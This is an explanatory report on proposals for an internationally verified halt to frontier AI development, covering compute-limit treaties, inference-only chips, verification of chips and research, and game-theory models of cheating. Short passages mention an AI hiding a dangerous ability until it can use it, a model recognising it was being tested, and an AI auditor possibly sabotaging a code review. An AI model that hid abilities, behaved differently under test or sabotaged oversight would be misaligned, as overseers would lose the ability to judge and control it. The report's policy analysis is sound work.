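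Governments can improve these odds in two ways. They can shorten R by establishing legal powers, hiring inspectors and writing emergency procedures before they need them, which would help with steering as much as with a halt. They can also lengthen T. A limit that tripled the doubling time would triple how long a response could take and still arrive in time, and would give treaty members more time to respond to cheating.

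Neither helps if G is close to one, as it would be if an AI hid a dangerous ability until it could use it. Any response that began with the warning would then be too slow. Only a limit already in force could prevent the harm, and it would have to be set without knowing exactly where the danger began.

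## Designs for an international halt

Since late 2025, researchers have published three detailed designs for an international halt. All three depend on the United States and China taking part, and control AI mainly by controlling chips. They differ most in timing. One would stop frontier development as soon as the agreement took effect, another would let it continue for years under inspection before a pause, and the newest would replace the chips that developers need for training.

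### A ban on large training runs

The strictest design is a treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, followed by a conference version in 2026. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit, and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year, took about five times the limit. Companies could keep selling models like these but could not train successors on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and they think setting the limit too high could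 be disastrous.

A limit on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability. After five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers to find violations.

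The research ban is the most intrusive part of the design because officials have to know what scientists are working on to enforce it, whereas they can count chips without knowing much about what the chips' owners think. Scher and colleagues describe the ban as narrow but expect that it may have to expand. It would be hard to keep narrow, because a method that makes a small medical model cheaper to train may also work for a frontier model.

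To enforce the compute limits, governments would first have to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would trace them through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and inspections. Nobody would then be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections.

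The chip limit makes the training limit easier to enforce. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and a well-run cluster might achieve half that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP but about four years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to pass the upper limit sooner would have to connect many small clusters or hide a large one.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly, for instance by lowering the limits as algorithms improve. The drawback is that most countries would have to obey limits they had no vote on.

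The treaty would still need those countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could put economic pressure on countries that refused to join.

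Violators would face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chip-making supplies. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt the project, which could mean anything from sabotage to military force. Such threats might deter a small state, but they are less convincing against the two founding members, the United States and China. If either broke the agreement, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power's data centres.

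Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It also opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist, so they include a version that governments could introduce in stages.

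Waiting for that political will could make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which developments would undermine such a treaty and how hard each would be to reverse. It rates the spread of chip production beyond a few trackable factories as difficult to reverse, and the release of AI models that can act autonomously as almost impossible to reverse. These developments can also make each other worse. For example, a method for training a model across scattered sites becomes much more dangerous if governments have already lost track of many chips.

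### A pause at the level of top experts

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would let AI advance much further before stopping it. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents a policy recommendation as a fictional history of the next 14 years. In this history, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

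In one scenario, two countries sign an agreement in 2029 to avoid an AI race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises the rules of the pause. Each country declares how much computing power it has, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research has to be transparent. National regulators enforce the rules at home, and each country inspects the other.

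If the deal fails, each side can disable the computing power that the other has built since the deal began. This would keep either country from starting a new race with a huge stock of chips built up during the agreement. But a government that secretly protected its own chips could disable its rival's and take the lead, so both sides would need to be sure that their switches worked.

Existing AI stays in use, and safety research continues during the pause. The plan also allows computing power to grow. Before the pause, most progress comes from adding chips, while the two governments slow improvements in algorithms. This makes progress easier to track, because inspectors can monitor chips more easily than algorithms.

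The pause begins when AI reaches a given level of ability, whereas MIRI's limits are fixed amounts of compute. A test of ability does not become obsolete when algorithms improve, but two rival governments would have to agree on the result. That could be hard, because METR's results suggest that a model might exceed top experts at programming long before it matched them at tasks that need judgement.

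Scher and colleagues would consider 2035 too late, because they want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and AI at the level of top experts could presumably do that. But such AI could also do much of the safety work during a pause, which the weaker systems allowed under MIRI's treaty could not. Whether Plan A stops at the right point therefore depends on whether people can keep expert-level AI under control long enough to benefit from that work.

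The AI Futures Project has drawn criticism from both directions. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, according to Semafor, but the case for a pause does not depend on that outcome being inevitable. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and said people can enjoy the growth AI brings only if they avoid the risks.

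People who favour a stricter ban object that Plan A lets researchers share their discoveries. Someone might publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and controls on large data centres would then be of little use. These critics cite the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published and OpenAI and Anthropic then built on.

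Defenders of the plan reply that it does slow work on algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Secrecy could also weaken the deal, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. Publishing research on algorithms helps each side see what the other might be able to do, but it also helps everyone else do the same things. The critics' objection is therefore strong if researchers are likely to find such an algorithm soon, and weaker if most improvements in algorithms work only with very large amounts of compute.

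Another variant would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. One supporter of Plan A thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project also describes a longer and stricter shutdown, called Plan S, and concedes that it might be better than Plan A.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the project's own warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. The late start is also a risk. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a deal signed three years from now will come after nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth.

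Governments could start sooner within their own borders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would be worthwhile despite competition from China. Companies could use the chips freed by the slowdown to sell access to existing models or to do safety research. The group wants any such policy to become international as early as possible.

### Chips that cannot train frontier models

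In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which can only run finished models, for example to answer questions.

When a model answers a question, which is called inference, a chip reads the model's weights and passes the question through the network. Training also requires the chip to work out how each weight contributed to an error and then adjust the weights. Engineers can design a chip that does inference well but lacks what it needs to train models efficiently. They can even build the weights of one approved model into the circuits, so that nobody can adjust them.

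In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint ran in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say that model-specific chips already exist but are currently a poor investment, because developers replace their best models so often. A pause on new models would make the chips more attractive.

Companies could therefore keep running existing models and earning money from AI while governments gradually retired the older chips. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed "preserves". The pause would begin when governments agreed to end production of the older chips, even if no test had shown danger. It could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training became more efficient.

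The design relies on a supply chain with very few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. It concludes that governments could stop production entirely if necessary, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

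The size of the transactions also helps. *AI breakout time* points out that officials can trace a $400 million sale of a lithography machine more easily than a $40,000 sale. But *How to Catch a GPU* warns that secret factories become more feasible if governments have to control less advanced chips. The hardwired pause therefore works best while frontier training needs vast amounts of the most advanced hardware.

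Training a frontier model currently takes a very large number of chips. William Fithian, a statistician, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A violator trying to train a model well beyond it would have to take over a fleet at least that large and disguise its use. Inspectors might miss a small model trained on one computer, but that would not break a pause on frontier models.

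The researchers assume that the United States and China each want to pause if they can confirm that the other has paused. Fithian thinks that if a superpower refused to pause, other countries could slow it by restricting its supplies, but that stopping it would be much harder. The United States could also pause alone for a while to encourage China to join, though not for the full ten years.

### Whether the threat of collapse would deter cheating

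Eichengreen and his colleagues argue that a country has reason to keep its promise because it is playing a repeated game, in which cheating today risks the benefits of all future cooperation. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to a country, and each year's delay reduces the present value of a benefit by a tenth. All future years together are then worth 9 units. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a violation, and the agreement collapses when they do, a country that cheats loses 7.2 units on average. Cheating is worthwhile only if the secret gain is larger than that.

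This account is convincing for a country tempted by a modest commercial advantage, but less so for one that could gain superintelligence. A government that expects to gain a permanent lead may not care that the agreement will collapse, because it will no longer need the other side's cooperation. The threat of collapse can deter such a government only if its rivals would detect the violation early enough to stop it from gaining that lead.

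The three researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the proposal. Governments would need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Policymakers might lose patience, and the companies owning the approved models could become monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that political will might be the hardest part, although he thought a serious AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could change minds quickly.

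Inference-only chips would also leave developers some ways to make AI more capable. They could give an existing model better tools, let it work on a problem for longer or have many copies work together. They could even use it to look for better training methods to adopt when the pause ended. The Hugging Face attack came from finished models running on a task, so the pause would not prevent a similar attack by models that governments had already approved.

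Building a model permanently into a chip would also make dangerous flaws harder to fix. Developers can ordinarily correct a model by training it further, but in this case they might have to replace the chips or rely on software to block bad outputs. Governments would therefore have to test a model very carefully before allowing anyone to build it into millions of chips.

Other proposals would keep chips that can train AI models but add controls to them. A chip might carry a tamper-proof limit on its total number of operations, run only authorised models or stop working when its licence expired. Governments could loosen these controls without replacing the hardware, but a thief or a dishonest government might also be able to loosen them. It is harder to enable training on a chip that lacks the necessary circuits.

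### How the designs compare

The table sets out the main rules.

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some AI research, and more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | During the pause, advances beyond top-expert level and training outside audited clusters | Production of training-capable chips and training of new frontier models |
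| Still allowed | Existing models, free training below 10²² FLOP, and approved training up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Supervised development until the pause, then existing models and safety research | Existing approved models and declared research in preserves |
| What starts the stop | The agreement taking effect | AI reaching the level of top experts, in 2035 in the scenario | A decision to end production |
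| Who decides | A US-China council that can admit others | The two governments, with national regulators and mutual inspection | The two governments, preferably with others |
| Response to a violation | Trade controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project | If the deal fails, disabling the other side's newer computing power | Loss of future cooperation |
| Length | Until developers can proceed safely, possibly decades | Five years | About ten years |

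MIRI's agreement gives the most protection against smaller and more efficient training runs, but only by controlling small clusters and some research. Under the hardwired pause, inspectors would look for much larger violations, so governments could probably enforce it more easily at first. Its protection would weaken if algorithms improved enough for a violator to match the frontier with a few thousand old chips.

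*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every limit on compute may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. A treaty works only while dangerous runs stay above that point. Lowering the legal limit to cover smaller runs does not help if inspectors cannot find them.

Plan A requires less sacrifice at the beginning, which may make it easier for governments to accept. But they would have to stop when AI can do the work of top experts, and by then the commercial and military reasons to continue would be much stronger. To make up for that, governments would have to use the years of inspection before 2035 to build enough trust and enough ability to catch cheating.

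### Stopping now or stopping after a warning

Governments could also sign a treaty that stops development only if tests show danger. Under the conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

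*Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The Institute for Progress's version of pacing is also conditional, but it relies on incentives instead of an order to stop.

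A conditional treaty sacrifices less if AI turns out to be safe, because development continues unless tests indicate danger. It also lets people learn from new systems. Governments that reject a halt today might accept one that depends on evidence of danger, particularly if they think that evidence will never appear.

The earlier worked example (a 5% chance of danger, a permanent loss of 100 and a loss of 1 from waiting) shows when that saving is worth the risk. Suppose that, under a conditional treaty, false alarms would cause the same delay for one safe system in ten. The average loss from delay would then be 0.855 higher under a halt now than under the conditional treaty. Each percentage point added to the chance of finding and stopping a real danger reduces the average loss by 0.05, so a halt now is better only if it raises that chance by more than about 17 points.

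If, for instance, tests catch half of all real dangers and a stop then holds 80% of the time, the conditional treaty prevents 40% of the disasters. A halt now would have to prevent more than 57% to justify its additional drawbacks. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who takes the danger seriously can still reasonably prefer the conditional treaty if they trust the tests.

There are good reasons not to trust the tests yet. For example, Astra often recognised that it was being tested. People also have to interpret the results, and the AI Futures Project warns that because judging risk is subjective, pacing based on risk assessment is more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

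*AI breakout time* argues that triggering a pause later, at a higher threshold, also leaves other parties less time to respond if someone breaks it. A cheat who starts with a model just below the dangerous level may need only one more training run to reach it, much less than one who starts with a weak model.

Disagreement over an ambiguous result could use up the little time left. For example, Anthropic had already had its July models for months when METR gave its judgement on them in November. If a similar question arose under a treaty, a government whose company was ahead would have a strong incentive to ask for another test.

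A treaty could reduce this problem by making a stop the default. Development would pause at each agreed threshold unless the parties accepted evidence that it was safe to continue, much as in OpenAI's November proposal. An inconclusive test would then extend the pause. Governments would lose more from a false alarm, but nobody could keep building just by disputing the results.

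## How compliance would be checked, and for how long checks would hold

The United States and China would each keep to a halt only if it could tell whether the other was doing the same. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how the two governments might check. They have in mind a rich state that will spend billions of dollars on secret AI work and perhaps billions more on fooling inspectors. They aim to make cheating far harder, though not impossible, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

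They conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed one very soon, although most of the methods they describe still need years of development. Physical access often makes up for the missing technology. An inspector who can walk into a data centre and count chips needs much less equipment than one who has to check from abroad.

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and shipping to a monitored data centre. Anyone trying to cheat would have to divert chips along the way, because secret factories for frontier chips are not yet feasible.

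The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

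Governments could do better than this because they can order owners to declare their chips. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This work could start now. Anyone cheating would have to keep some chips off the register from the beginning or get them past the cameras later.

Chips could also report their own location, which would make many visits unnecessary. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. It would sign its answers with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could have another device answer while the real chip worked somewhere else. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably not secure enough to stop the most capable states from doing this, and that better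 ones were at least two years away. It might be quicker to attach a separate secure processor to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, but engineers would first have to find the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes methods like these as "unevenly mature in practice".

### Finding hidden data centres

Governments would have to search for undeclared chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place beside such a small building. One researcher's program for finding data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

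The table shows what hidden clusters of three sizes could do. The times are based on each H100 doing about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier calculation for 16 chips.

| Hidden H100s | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 2 days | 7 weeks |
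| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 3 weeks | 15 months |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioners | 8 months | 13 years |

How much a hidden cluster matters therefore depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks, but it would be of little use for building a successor to GPT-6 Astra. If Fithian's estimate that Astra took more than 100,000 chips is right, even 10,000 similar chips would need more than three years to repeat the training run with the same methods.

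Electricity records can help find data centers, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. A government that deliberately hid a site would be harder to catch. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. It predicts that, as limits fall, the search for hidden chips will stop working before the other checks do. Its 10,000-chip estimate rests on one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

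A cheat could also split a training run among several small sites connected by the internet. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips anyone may keep without inspection, limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. *The Closing Window* warns that a competent cheat might evade the traffic checks, and that lower chip limits would make inspection more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart therefore put more trust in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for the buildings that house them.

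### Telling training from other uses

Most proposals for a halt would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would also have to check that known chips were not training new ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with simple methods could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That is plausible at a site where inspectors can question staff, examine the hardware and read the records, but on-site inspection does not help with sites that inspectors don't know about.

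One method resembles a financial audit. The data centre keeps a log of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the unexplained chip time and work out whether it would be enough for a forbidden run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, if inspectors can account for 99% of the chip time, the rest is equivalent to 100 chips working continuously, which would need about eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If they can account for only 90%, the rest is equivalent to 1,000 chips, which would need about three weeks.

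Anyone cheating would have to disguise training as permitted work. The audit needs a computer facility that both governments trust not to leak the code and data they send there, and Scher and Thiergart consider that a lot to ask. Inspectors could monitor power use instead, without seeing any code, but a state that knew what they were looking for could probably fool them.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During a large training run, chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's weights, which takes far more data than sending a written answer to a user. Inspectors could allow 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it couldn't usefully join a larger training run. This would need only small changes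 to existing technology, plus inspectors on site to make sure nobody added a cable. A group of 128 H100s could still train a model alone, and at the rate used in the table it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. This doesn't settle whether the declared work is allowed, and it doesn't cover undeclared chips. If every method leaves doubt, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. That is reliable, but the owners lose the use of their chips.

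Agreements that depend on a model's abilities, such as Plan A, also require inspectors to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. A secure area on the chip could run an agreed test without revealing the weights to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. But current chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state, and even a secure test can miss a dangerous ability.

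All these checks become much harder once someone has trained a model that is too dangerous to run. *The Closing Window* points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it, so inspectors would have to watch very small clusters. They also could not rely on a promise to delete the model. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

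### Monitoring restricted research

Research leaves less physical evidence than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden work on better algorithms. He cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so a violator could do much of the early work on a few hidden servers.

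A secret team would find it harder to hide the use of its discoveries than the research itself. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones are useful. Inspectors would monitor the largest clusters, and if they reviewed the code for each training run there, they could look for undeclared methods. The team could then use its discoveries only on chips it had also hidden.

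Inspectors could watch known AI companies more closely by stationing auditors there full-time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978, and by requiring companies to register research plans in advance. An AI system could also read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most trade secrets from the human inspectors. But the inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and the AI might try to sabotage the review. Human auditors could start work much sooner than a reliable AI reviewer could.

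Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful ways to detect secret projects, and both are available now. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Scher roughly estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if several leading researchers disappeared into a secret programme.

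These methods depend on people who might talk, and a secret project would need very few staff if AI systems could do the research themselves, though it would still need chips and a capable model. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem and recommends preventing the development and spread of models that can automate AI research. He also warns that governments could misuse some of these methods to repress opponents or suppress legitimate science.

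### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If better methods multiply what developers can get from each operation by r every year, then after t years a limit of C admits a model equivalent to one trained today with

C × rᵗ.

If the annual multiplier is three, then after three years a training run at a fixed limit could achieve what would take 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute today. For MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4.

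*The Closing Window* cites estimates of the actual rate ranging from three to 60 times a year. MIRI's limit would allow a model equivalent to GPT-4 after about two years and nine months at the lowest estimate, and after about nine months at the highest. At the highest, three years of progress would multiply the effective limit by 216,000. Governments can't set a safe limit several years in advance when the estimates differ this much.

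They could keep lowering the limit instead. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years they would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to keep capability at the same level. But the same gains would help cheaters, because about 370 chips could then do what 10,000 do today. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips but would probably miss one with 370.

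Research bans like the one in MIRI's treaty are meant to slow this erosion. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would allow only about 1.4 times as much after three years, instead of 27 times. If progress slowed by only a factor of three, because the remaining researchers concentrated on the best ideas, it would allow three times as much. Either would be a large improvement, but both estimates assume that governments can enforce the ban and that AI systems don't replace the missing researchers.

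### How long the other side has to respond

Inspectors have to discover a breakout, a secret or open advance beyond the agreed limit, while the other side can still respond, but they don't have to prevent every one. The time available for this is the response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the window shrinks during a pause and how long two rivals would go on paying for enough monitoring.

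The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower continues, the follower takes longer than six months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn and must rely more on its own research. In the simplest version, the time to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

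where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader.

Suppose the gap is six units. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and, at first, 0.8 from the leader, so δ is 0.8/6, or about 13%. The follower takes about 12 months to close the gap, rather than the six it would take at its starting speed of one unit a month, because it gains less from the leader as the gap narrows. When the gap has halved, that gain is only 0.4 units a month.

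A paused leader therefore has about a year to notice a follower that cheats on the first day, and less if the follower cheats later. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that their total compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner even though the gap in capability has not changed. In his full model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two.

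To see whether the agreement would survive this, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the other side catches it in time, the race resumes. With a probability p of that happening, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2p

on average. This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so even a moderate chance of timely detection makes honesty the better choice. But inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of success as the window shrinks, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race.

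At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, enough inspection to deter cheating is worthwhile for the two countries only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, after which both countries would do better to let the agreement lapse.

The agreement lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it. This lowers the risk of disaster while they cooperate and raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country is willing to pay more for inspection. A window of 5.4 months is then enough, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much instead, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs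 twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Several inputs, including the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs himself, and he acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and control. Small changes to the inputs can change the results a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation can't begin at the assumed monitoring cost.

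The model also assumes that the leader would respond to cheating. With the much higher risk of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, the leader would at first rather be overtaken than restart the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. Advocates who consider a race close to suicidal therefore have to explain why a cheat would expect the other side to start one.

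Deterrence in this model also provides weak protection. It works by making cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which is far too high if one successful breakout could cause extinction. To reduce that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times the most that either would pay for in Gan's example.

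A treaty should control growth in computing power as well as its use. If total compute stopped growing, this cause of the shrinking window would disappear. MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause could both limit that growth, but Plan A allows it. Secret improvements in algorithms would shorten the window too, and Plan A's five-year pause would give researchers plenty of time to make them.

### Whether inspection would reveal too much

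Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring takes but leaves out the information it reveals. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who sees enough of a military data centre to rule out forbidden training might also learn what the armed forces use it for and how to attack it, but with less access the inspector might miss the training. For some sites, there may be no level of access that satisfies one side and is safe for the other.

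The objection is serious for AI because armed forces use the same kinds of chips as companies. A government that was complying might still refuse to let inspectors in, and its rival could not tell whether it was cheating. *The Closing Window* describes the same problem with classified research, since a state would have to show that it had no secret AI programme.

Supporters of verification reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That precedent applies better to counting chips than to inspecting what they compute, because inspecting computations could reveal war plans or intelligence targets, while counting weapons reveals how many a country has.

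Checks could also reveal less to inspectors. Without entering a base, inspectors can use satellite images, power connections and sales records to help determine whether chips have gone to a secret site. Keeping outside connections slow limits large training runs without exposing code, and an automated reviewer could report only violations. But checks from outside are weakest for small sites, and automated review is the least ready of these methods. Switching chips off reveals very little, but no army would switch off computers it relied on.

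How much this matters depends on how many chips the armed forces insist on keeping from inspectors. 1,000 uninspected chips on each side would be a serious gap under MIRI's limit, but less than 1% of what a violator would need under an agreement that restricted only training runs as large as Astra's. In the second case, both governments might accept the risk. *The Closing Window* concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive checks today, but says they might if they came to see such checks as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

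## Who could order a stop, in past treaties and in today's politics

Inspectors can discover that a country is breaking an agreement, but someone else has to order it to stop and decide what to do if it refuses. Governments have tried to create that kind of authority for nuclear weapons and for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They did much better with the chemicals, but people who propose an international body for AI usually compare it to a nuclear one.

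### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, beginning with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

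Baruch also wanted quick and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules. The Security Council could impose binding sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France) could veto its decisions. Baruch asked them to give up the veto over punishments in atomic cases, which would have let a majority act even against a great power.

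The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic bombs before arranging inspections, and he would not give up the veto. As the Soviets saw it, the plan would make a country without bombs open its territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it needed Soviet consent to go ahead. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

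Abolishing the veto would not have solved the enforcement problem. If the Council had voted to punish the Soviet Union, only other great powers could have carried out the decision, possibly by going to war. MIRI's proposed AI treaty would face the same problem if the United States or China broke it.

Baruch could offer to give up every atomic bomb in the world because the US government owned them all. Nobody can make that offer for AI, because private companies own the leading models and both the US and China have companies near the frontier. But the Soviet complaint that a freeze favours whoever is ahead applies to AI too. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, so China could easily see a limit as a way to keep it in second place.

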